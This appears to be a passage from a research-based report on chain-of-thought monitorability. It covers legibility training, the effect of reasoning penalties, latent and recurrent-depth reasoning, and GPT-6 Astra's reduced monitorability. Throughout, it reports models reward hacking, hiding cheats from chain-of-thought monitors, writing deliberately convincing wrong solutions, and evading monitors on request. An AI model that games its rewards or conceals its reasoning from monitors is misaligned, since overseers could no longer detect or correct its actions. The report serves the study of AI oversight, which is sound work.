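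A minimum number of reasoning tokens would therefore be a poor requirement for buyers to set. How much the model's reasoning has shortened is more informative, but usually only the developer has both the earlier and later versions. The developer can run the same cue tests on both and publish the results, including how consistently each version answers. A customer who sees only the finished model can still plant cues in test tasks and check whether its reasoning reveals them.

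Other uses of compute may improve monitoring more than longer reasoning does. Xiong and colleagues trained two models first on mathematics, code and science, and then on tasks that required following precise instructions. The second stage raised the best average monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. Such training happens once, whereas longer reasoning uses more compute for every action. But the gain may be partly superficial, because models with higher scores attended more to the prompt and less to their own reasoning when they answered. Anwar and colleagues expect most errors with current models to come from the monitor's judgement rather than from hidden meanings in the text. If so, the operator could do better by using a stronger monitor or letting it reason for longer.

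If an operator has a model write more, the extra tokens should address what the monitor has to decide. Two sentences on whether the company must keep the customer records would help more than another page about the order of the clean-up. A general instruction to disclose every influence could backfire. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model that listed all its inputs as influential would get a perfect result on their measure. A monitor that believed the list would catch every real influence but wrongly flag all the other inputs, for a score of 1 × 0 = 0.

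## The accuracy cost of reasoning that is easy to check

A developer can also train a model to write reasoning that others find easy to check. In 2024, OpenAI researchers measured how this training affects accuracy, using models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school word problems.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model in the usual way, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

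In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made almost 16,000 judgements. They could reliably judge solutions from the starting model, but they were slower with solutions from the trained model and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell furthest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where a reviewer is most useful.

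### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check, adapting a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A prover writes solutions, and a verifier scores how likely each one is to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover's reward is highest when the verifier gives a high score to a right solution in the helpful role, or to a wrong one in the sneaky role.

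The game is designed to produce two properties, which real models only approximate. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts all of its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whichever prover of the same kind writes it.

Each round begins with a fresh verifier, which learns from equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In the first round, these come from the starting model. In later rounds, some come from earlier provers, so the verifier learns to reject the tricks that fooled its predecessors. A fresh prover then trains against the new verifier. Its reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of attempts at the same problem:

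- Above the average: the difference from the average, counted as positive if the solution fits the role and negative if it doesn't
- Below the average: −1

Four attempts might earn these rewards:

| Score minus average | Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | Right | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| +0.4 | Wrong | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

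Even in the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier scores low gets less reward than a wrong one it scores high, which may be one reason accuracy suffered. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

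In the first round, the sneaky prover's mistakes were easy to see. One solution subtracted 110 from 150 and got 33. By round 3, a solution about sharing the price of paint was sound except for one arithmetic error. It divided 1,150 square feet by 400 and got 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers against them with three rewards. After the first round, no attacker beat a verifier one hundredth the size of the prover within 8,000 training steps. A verifier one thousandth the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. With a verifier one ten-thousandth the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not grow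 more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poor tuning could explain both failures, but a developer can't assume that any small verifier will work.

Although the training never used the contractors' judgements, they also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds, until they did as well as they had with the starting model's. In a smaller pilot study with design flaws, they became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes. Both provers are the same network with different prompts, so training a model this way also makes it able to write convincing wrong solutions on request.

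### The size of the tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems, while the model trained only for right answers solved 80%. According to OpenAI's summary, training for checkability achieved half of the possible gain in accuracy, so the starting model must have solved about 40%.

| Training | Problems solved | Errors by time-limited reviewers |
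|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% | Baseline |
| Checkability | 60% | About the same as the baseline |
| Right answers only | 80% | Nearly twice the baseline |

The legibility tax is the accuracy lost by training for solutions that are easy to check, here 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

Whether a buyer should accept that loss depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose a reviewer checks each model's solutions to 1,000 problems and is as likely to misjudge a correct solution as a wrong one. The reviewer's error rate is twice as high for the more accurate model, but that model makes 200 mistakes instead of 400, so the reviewer lets through the same number of wrong solutions from each model.

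| Reviewer's error rate (checkable / right answers only) | Wrong solutions accepted, either model | Right solutions accepted, checkable model | Right solutions accepted, more accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 40 | 540 | 640 |
| 20% / 40% | 80 | 480 | 480 |
| 25% / 50% | 100 | 450 | 400 |

On these assumptions, accepting the lower accuracy makes sense only if reviewers misjudge more than a fifth of even the checkable solutions. The calculation probably favors the more accurate model too much, because that model's solutions lost the most legibility on problems it couldn't reliably solve, which account for most of its wrong solutions. But a reviewer with more than 45 seconds might judge a convoluted solution more accurately.

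The method also needs training problems with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for decisions such as whether an agent should delete an old customer database. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the loss of accuracy because the prover had to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a clear argument.

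### One model to solve, another to explain

Kim and Lee built a solver and a translator, both based on the small model Llama-2-7B. They trained the solver only to get right answers, then left it unchanged. The translator reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution with the same final answer. A verifier based on Qwen2-1.5B scores the new solution.

The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee show it the right answer so that it can argue for a different one. In the ordinary role, the translator earns more for a more convincing translation if the solver was right. It loses points for convincing the verifier when the solver was wrong, so training discourages it from covering up the solver's mistakes.

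On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The scores of the first two trained systems differ by a single problem, so the accuracy loss almost disappeared. In the same setting, the ordinary game lowered accuracy by almost 35 points. Kim and Lee acknowledge that some of that loss may have had another cause, since their single prover wrote its proof without thinking first. Current reasoning models already think before they reply, so training only the reply to be checkable might avoid much of the loss without a second model. Kim and Lee leave that test to future work.

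The translator has to run after the solver, which adds to the price of every answer it translates. Suppose the solver writes 2,000 tokens and the translator turns them into 500. Suppose also that tokens cost $15 per million to write and $8 per million to read, and that both models write 100 tokens a second.

- Solver's writing: 3 cents and 20 seconds
- Translator's reading and writing: 1.6 + 0.75 = 2.35 cents, and at least 5 seconds
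- Saving for a monitor that reads 500 tokens instead of 2,000: 1.2 cents

The net increase is 1.15 cents per answer. An operator can also skip the translation when nobody will check the answer, whereas a model trained to be checkable is less accurate whether or not anyone checks.

Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check.

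The translation need not show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, and 99.8% of translations did, but the translator can use different reasoning to reach it. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. It matters a great deal with the customer database, because the solver might delete anything with "old" in its name and the translator could still write a sound argument for the deletion from the query logs. An operator who uses a translator should therefore give the translation to the person who approves the action and the solver's own chain of thought to the monitor.

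### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek had a milder problem with legibility when it trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The chain of thought often mixed languages. DeepSeek added a second term to the reward:

reward = correct + (words in the target language ÷ all words)

If 900 of 1,000 words are in English, the second term is 0.9. Writing the other 100 in English would add 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a right answer. DeepSeek compared training with and without this term and reported that it slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable text.

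This reward mainly helps human readers, since a language-model monitor can usually read both languages. It also doesn't depend on whether the stated reason is the real one. A real reason, such as "I will delete this because the name contains old", scores the same as a made-up one if both are in English.

### Penalties on what the reasoning admits

Rewarding the content of the reasoning is riskier. In training, models often learn to reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Models often write such plans in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *CoT Monitoring* that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more of this cheating than one that saw only its actions and outputs.

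Baker and colleagues tried penalising a model whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this pressure improved the model, but under too much it kept cheating and stopped writing about it. Because this is hard to detect, they argued that developers may have to leave the reasoning alone and give up whatever performance the pressure would have gained. They called this loss a monitorability tax, a name OpenAI later also gave to the extra compute for a smaller model that thinks for longer.

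Google produced another example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any released model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

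A search of the reasoning for suspicious words would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If cheating rose by the same 26% as suspicious features, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent cheats rose from about 11 to 46. The penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions of cheating, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader.

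A calculation shows why a larger penalty wouldn't have helped. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests, loses F points if its reasoning mentions cheating, and passes 90% of the time when it cheats and 50% when it works honestly.

- Honest work: 0.5
- Cheating openly: 0.9 − F
- Cheating silently: 0.9

Silent cheating earns the most reward however large F is. But if the model needs to plan a cheat in writing to do it well, and silent cheating passes only 40% of the time, any F above 0.4 makes honest work the best choice. The same penalty can therefore teach a model to work honestly if it needs to write its plan down, or to hide its cheating if it doesn't. This may be why mild pressure did some good in Baker and colleagues' experiment. A penalty can also stop working as models improve and no longer need to write their plans down.

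Better tests avoid the problem. If a stricter grader passes only 30% of cheats, honest work earns more than either kind of cheating, and the developer doesn't need to alter the reasoning.

### Hiding without a penalty

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not always keep it easy to check, though. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with deliberately faulty rewards that applied only to the output. In one task, they rewarded answers that exceeded the word limit in the prompt. In another, the model compared two answers that people had rated equally good, and they gave it a higher reward for favouring Gemini's answer over Claude's. In the third, they gave it a point for programs that passed some of the tests but failed at least one. They also trained control models on the same tasks with correct rewards.

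The models with faulty rewards followed them in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases. In the word-limit task, a model would plan how to stay within the limit and then write up to three times that length. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor hardly helped. On the comparison task, it caught no more than a weak one, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written the answer.

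These models were neither penalised nor rewarded for being open, and the prompt kept steering their reasoning towards the stated task. Removing the word limit, so that the prompt no longer conflicted with the reward, did not raise the average monitorability score, which was 0.21 with the limit and 0.19 without it.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what seems to earn the reward. They first train the model with the faulty reward, saving sample outputs and their scores. Another language model reads the samples whose scores vary most and proposes eight descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the description that most raises an untrained model's reward. They then restart training with that description in the prompt for half of the attempts, and train the model to write the same reasoning and outputs without it.

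After this, the monitor flagged 85% of the cases, up from 18%. Models wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution" before producing one. The average monitorability score rose less, from 0.13 to 0.37, because false alarms also increased. Some of these were real mistakes by the monitor. Others came from the comparison task, where control models now wrote that they were aiming for a tie regardless of quality, which looked suspicious even though their correct reward favoured it.

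The method needs two full training runs, so it roughly doubles the compute for this stage. It also leaves most of the bad behaviour in place, since the models still followed the faulty rewards in 79% of cases. Its most valuable product may be the descriptions of what the reward favoured, one of which was "solutions that would fail at least one valid test". A developer who read that after the first run could fix the grader and use the second run to train a model that writes working code.

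### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the action

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning directly, but in a way that gives the model little to gain by leaving things out. Their reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the model's own output. For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, and each attempt earns

reward = log p(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − log(average of p(output | prompt, reasoning) over all attempts)

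with the result divided by the output's length. Suppose there are four attempts, and one of them ends in a one-word decision to delete the database. With that attempt's own reasoning, the model would make this decision with a probability of 0.8. With the reasoning from the other three, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average of all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning were empty talk that fitted any decision equally well, all four probabilities would be the same and the reward would be zero.

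Two further rules limit the side effects. The reward is capped, so it stops increasing once the reasoning is among the most informative quarter. The model is also penalised if it starts to produce different outputs from the same reasoning, because it could otherwise develop a private code in which an innocent phrase stands for a harmful action. The training uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

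In the hardest test, a small coding model had already learned to cheat while hiding it from a monitor. Anwar and colleagues compared several ways of retraining it:

| Retraining | Tokens of reasoning | Tasks where it cheats | Tasks it really solves | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
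| Full method | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| No penalty for changed outputs | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The full method cut undetected cheats from about 850 to 170 per 1,000 tasks. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, because an honest plan followed by honest code replaces the hidden cheat. The rest came from revelation, where the model still cheats but its reasoning reveals the cheat. Longer reasoning alone achieved little. Without the penalty for changed outputs, the monitor caught a larger share of the cheats, but the model solved fewer than half as many tasks and the false alarm rate was five times as high.

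Here, more informative reasoning came with better work, the opposite of a legibility tax. But the researchers started from a deliberately damaged model, so much of the gain came from repairing that damage. The extra 184 tokens per task would cost about 0.3 cents at $15 per million tokens.

Other tests needed fewer extra tokens, or none. A customer-support model had learned to deny product defects and to keep that plan out of its reasoning. After retraining, the share of cases in which it denied defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The reasoning stayed about the same length. A model that had not been deliberately damaged also became easier to predict. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while the reasoning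 became 11% shorter.

The method worked less well on a model trained to write briefly. On difficult science questions, it restored 56% of the lost quality, as judged by a language model, and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24% and kept 73%. A plain reward for longer reasoning did about as well in this setting, so a developer could have gotten similar results by shortening the reasoning less.

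Another weakness of the reward is that it favours everything the reasoning reveals about the output, although only part of that helps a monitor, as Anwar and colleagues' earlier formula shows. The coding and customer-support results suggest that the useful part often increases too. When Anwar and colleagues removed sentences that merely copied the final answer into the reasoning, the monitors did almost as well. The team has not yet shown that the gains survive further training or hold for a model that tries to evade monitors, and it leaves long agent tasks to future work.

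### Where the pressure falls

A reward on reasoning is dangerous when the model can satisfy it by changing only the text. Under Google's penalty, the model could easily drop the incriminating words and still gain reward by cheating. Anwar and colleagues' reward falls when the model drops those words, because the output becomes harder to predict. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, a model in the helpful role can't earn a positive reward for a wrong solution, however well written, but this protection relies on an answer key.

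Even a penalty that seems neutral can lead a model's reasoning to stop matching its actions. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from the text it would have written before training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. One possible explanation is that the reward for cheating outweighed the penalty for changing the answer, but changing the reasoning brought no extra reward to offset its penalty, so the reasoning stayed as it was. Anwar and colleagues limit drift only in the output that follows from a given piece of reasoning, which leaves the model free to reason more openly.

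A developer can't tell from the reasoning alone whether a reward has made a model more honest or better at hiding what it does, because either change removes the suspicious sentences. Researchers could tell in these experiments because they had other evidence of what the model did. Google looked at features of the solutions, Anwar and colleagues ran tests that the model had never trained on, and Yan and Hewitt had the correct rewards to compare with. Such a check can also reduce accuracy. For example, if a developer holds back a fifth of a coding task's tests to catch cheating, the model can't learn from those tests, and some of the bugs that training on them would have corrected will remain.

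## Reasoning that is never written down

A model can also carry out several steps of reasoning in its internal numbers without writing them down, which researchers call latent reasoning. This can save tokens, but it leaves no text of those steps for a monitor to read. The larger the saving, the more extra tokens it takes to keep the reasoning in text so that it can be read before the model acts.

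### Why text is a bottleneck

A transformer chooses its next token by updating a long list of numbers at each of its layers. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the list has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model then picks one of 262,144 possible tokens. That choice conveys at most 18 bits, about a thousandth of what the list can hold.

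The network keeps its intermediate results for later tokens but, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out, an early layer can use a late layer's conclusion only after the model has written it down. Every token also needs its own pass through the layers, however little it adds. For example, an agent needs about 15 passes to write "No service has read this database since March, so deleting it should be safe," although the sentence contains only one finding and one conclusion.

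### Feeding the internal state back in

Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, skips the choice of a token. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that starts latent reasoning.
2. It runs a full pass and uses the last layer's numbers directly as its next input.
3. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps.
4. A second marker ends the latent reasoning, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

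Training starts with a model that writes out its steps. In each stage, the developers replace one more written step with a latent one, until no written steps are left. A later method, CODI, trains the model to reason with both written and latent steps, and pushes the internal numbers of the latent version towards those of the written version at one key token.

A latent step needs a full pass through the model, just as a token does. Latent reasoning saves compute by replacing a whole written step, which may take ten tokens, with a single pass.

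Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained two small models with each method, using six latent steps per question. On school arithmetic problems, they got these results, with each latent step counted as a token:

| Method | GPT-2 Small: accuracy | Tokens | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8% | 3 | 30.1% | 4 |
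| Written reasoning | 41.6% | 31 | 59.4% | 30 |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 9 | 35.7% | 10 |
| CODI | 42.2% | 12 | 56.0% | 13 |

With GPT-2 Small, CODI used 60% fewer tokens than written reasoning and was about as accurate. With the Llama model, it used 56% fewer tokens and was 3.4 percentage points less accurate. Coconut saved more tokens but was much less accurate. In an earlier study, Coconut reached 45.3% accuracy with the Llama model, which is better but still well below written reasoning.

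### Where the savings vanish

Latent reasoning seemed to do best on logic puzzles, which give a list of facts such as "every cat is a mammal" and ask whether something belongs to a category. On the harder of two puzzle sets, GPT-2 Small scored 98% using 16 tokens with Coconut, compared with 74% using 52 tokens with written reasoning. Coconut's inventors suggested that the latent steps were exploring several paths at once.

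Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by cutting the latent reasoning short. On both puzzle sets, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it to settle on their final answer.

The researchers then trained models that could each answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, so all three modes learned from the same data. On the puzzles, Coconut's latent mode did no better than answering immediately, and CODI's was within 0.4 points of answering immediately. The earlier advantage therefore probably came from training on worked solutions, which the earlier immediate-answer models had never seen. An operator solving such puzzles could drop the latent steps too and save even more compute. On arithmetic, the latent steps did help, but written reasoning was still more accurate.

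### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is a different approach, in which the model goes through some of its layers several times before it writes each token. People also call such a model a looped transformer. Arike (2025), in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, describes an early example called Huginn, which has three groups of layers:

- The first group turns the text into internal numbers.
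- The middle group combines these numbers with its own previous result and refines that result. This is the part that repeats.
- The last group turns the final result into a token.

Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so the model learned to work with few or many. In use, it can stop once another loop would barely change its prediction. This lets it use one or two loops for an easy word and many more for a hard one, much like an anytime algorithm.

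Unlike Coconut, Huginn normally starts afresh for each token, so its unwritten reasoning can't continue indefinitely across tokens. Its developers found that it could also start from the final state of the previous token, which removes this limit. Arike considers this the most worrying part of the work, although the model doesn't seem to perform better that way.

Huginn did much better than a version without loops on school mathematics and science questions. It also beat an open model with 7 billion parameters at mathematics and coding, but not that model's successor. These comparisons don't show that looping is efficient, because each loop adds computation. In a comment on Arike's review, the writer nostalgebraist pointed out that a developer could spend the same compute on a larger ordinary model. Nostalgebraist saw little evidence about which would work better.

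Suppose half of a network's computation is in the middle group, and this group runs four times. Each token then takes 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as much computation as before, so the looped model uses less compute overall only if it writes less than 40% as many tokens. If the group runs twice, each token takes 1.5 times as much computation, and the model has to write less than 67% as many tokens.

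Text also has an advantage for tasks with many intermediate results. As nostalgebraist noted, a loop has to fit everything into a state of fixed size, while a chain of thought can grow with the task. An agent that checks 200 services for links to the old customer database can write down each result and look it up later. A loop might solve one difficult step of that job without text, but it would have trouble storing all 200 results.

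Latent reasoning also slows training. An ordinary transformer can learn from every token of a text at the same time because the whole text already exists, but a latent step has to wait for the result of the one before. Huginn's developers limited the work by adjusting the model based on only the last eight loops, however many it had run. Arike suspects this keeps the model from learning long plans in its loops. Developers who want more useful latent reasoning may therefore have to accept slower training.

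### Counting the unwritten steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model could work out between one piece of readable text and the next. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of consecutive computation that a model can do without writing anything readable.

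In this count, one step combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add the numbers in each pair and another to add the two totals. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

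- First layer: multiply the input by a weight (1) and apply a function (1), for a depth of 2
- Second layer: multiply (1), add four results (2) and apply a function (1), for a depth of 4
- Output: multiply (1) and add four results (2), for a depth of 3

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the second layer runs three times before the network produces its output, the depth rises to 2 + 3 × 4 + 3 = 17. For a model that feeds its state back as Coconut does, Redwood Research multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of latent steps, so six steps would give 6 × 9 = 54. If the network instead wrote a readable token after every pass, its depth would stay at 9 no matter how many tokens it wrote, because the count restarts at each token.

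Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its maximum depth is only 2.6 times as great. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the smaller model's maximum depth.

Redwood Research allows more work in each step and gets a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, so depths can be compared only if they were counted by the same rules. The model's 26 layers account for 1,922 of this, and choosing a token accounts for the other 32. Running all the layers twice would give 2 × 1,922 + 32 = 3,876. Redwood Research estimates that ordinary growth in model size doubles depth only every three to four years, so running the layers twice would add about as much depth as three to four years of growth. A thousand Coconut-style latent steps would multiply depth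 by a thousand.

A developer can calculate the depth before training a model. An automatic calculator from Brown-Cohen and colleagues takes a few seconds, though its results for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than results that took hours to calculate by hand. Companies could therefore disclose the depth, as Redwood Research proposes, with almost no effort.

But depth only measures what a network could do. Coconut's latent steps add depth even on puzzles where the model doesn't need them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high count mainly because it repeats a simple calculation on 16 numbers many times in every layer, which adds almost nothing to its ability to reason. The measure also misses some changes, since training can teach a model to fit several reasoning steps into one pass without making the network deeper.

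### Reading latent reasoning afterwards

If people could reliably translate latent reasoning into text, they could save compute and still oversee the reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this on arithmetic, where the models did use their latent steps. They compared the numbers in each latent step with every token in the model's vocabulary and listed the ten closest tokens.

In one problem, Carmen does three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The tokens closest to successive latent steps included 30, 40 and 70, which are the minutes for the crosswords, the sudokus and both together. A search program checked whether a complete correct solution appeared in a sensible order in the lists of closest tokens. When the models answered correctly, it found one in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and method. It found one less often when they answered wrongly.

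This search needs the correct solution in advance, which a reviewer deciding whether to approve a deletion doesn't have. The researchers therefore developed a second method. It proposes what a latent step might mean, changes the question, and checks whether the latent step changes as expected. For example, if a step seems to mean 3 × 10 = 30, changing the number of crosswords in the question from three to four should turn the 30 into 40. The method found a verified explanation for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

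The method works worst on wrong answers, which are the ones a reviewer would most like to understand. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a failed translation could still be a sign that the answer may be wrong. If an agent's latent reasoning about a deletion can't be translated, the operator could have the agent reason again in writing.

The first part of decoding takes little compute, because the network already makes the same comparison whenever it chooses a token. Verifying an explanation takes more, because the model has to run again on each altered question. With the Llama model, CODI saves about 17 tokens per problem. If verifying an answer takes one extra run for each of three steps, at 13 tokens a run, it uses 39 tokens, more than twice the saving. On these figures, latent reasoning saves compute overall only if the operator verifies fewer than about 44% of answers.

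These models are tiny by current standards, and they were trained to replace steps that people had written, so it isn't surprising that their latent steps resemble the written ones. A model that learns latent reasoning only from rewards for correct answers would be less likely to reason in a way that people recognise. Redwood Research expects such models to develop concepts less like human ones or follow several lines of thought at once, and doubts that decoding could fully replace a readable chain of thought.

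### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says the company used recurrent depth for part of the model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused but did not deny that Astra uses the technique. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes a statement in which Pachocki put the depth of OpenAI's current models "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's leading model in 2023. If so, Astra can't be doing hundreds of latent steps between tokens.

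OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought. It compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mathematics problem solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
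| Obeys such instructions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |

The first row is a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured it and warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which uses other tasks, puts the time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same analysis gives 9.2 minutes when it excludes tests that are too easy for Astra, but excluding them probably makes the estimate too low.

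*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, had found that this horizon doubled roughly every year. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes just over three doublings. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering questions that require a chain of facts without writing out its reasoning, such as which city is the capital of the country where the composer of *Finlandia* was born.

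The second and third rows matter because a model that can shape its written reasoning on request might also be able to leave things out of it. OpenAI gave Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought described a quiet room with sunlight on a desk, and its answer was correct. For a question like that, a reader can't tell from the chain of thought how the model found the answer.

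Most of the drop in monitorability came from shorter reasoning. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in three tests but remained in two others, one of which covered destructive actions. In those two tests, something in the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. An operator can therefore recover some monitorability by making Astra write more, but this may not help much when the action is deleting a database.

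Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's answers were more open about using hints. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse. When told to avoid detection in tests, Astra evaded monitors more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the long reasoning that harder tasks require.

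Customers may have even less information, because they see only summaries of the reasoning. In the UK AI Security Institute's long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. The institute could generally follow the raw reasoning, but found it more compressed and more often unclear than that of earlier models.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests showed the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. The company also monitors all of Astra's tool use for misbehaviour, which takes significant compute, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

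### Capability or architecture

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why reading the chain of thought is becoming less reliable, none of which involves a change in architecture. First, models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, and some of that training pressure may reach the reasoning. Second, models are getting better at managing their own reasoning. Third, better initial training on text lets them do more without any written reasoning.

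OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Unlike in earlier models, this control grew during reinforcement learning, along with the model's ability to work without written reasoning. In a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and first author on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, attributed the drop in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence", not to architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought.

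The commentary doubts this. The drop was larger than earlier models would have suggested, and the commentary's author knows of nobody who predicted it. The author estimates that greater general ability alone should have produced a time horizon of about 5 to 9 minutes, but the actual figure was 30. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced control over the chain of thought, whereas with Astra it increased that control. So something else probably changed. Recurrent depth is one candidate, but other changes in training, including accidental pressure on the reasoning, could also be responsible.

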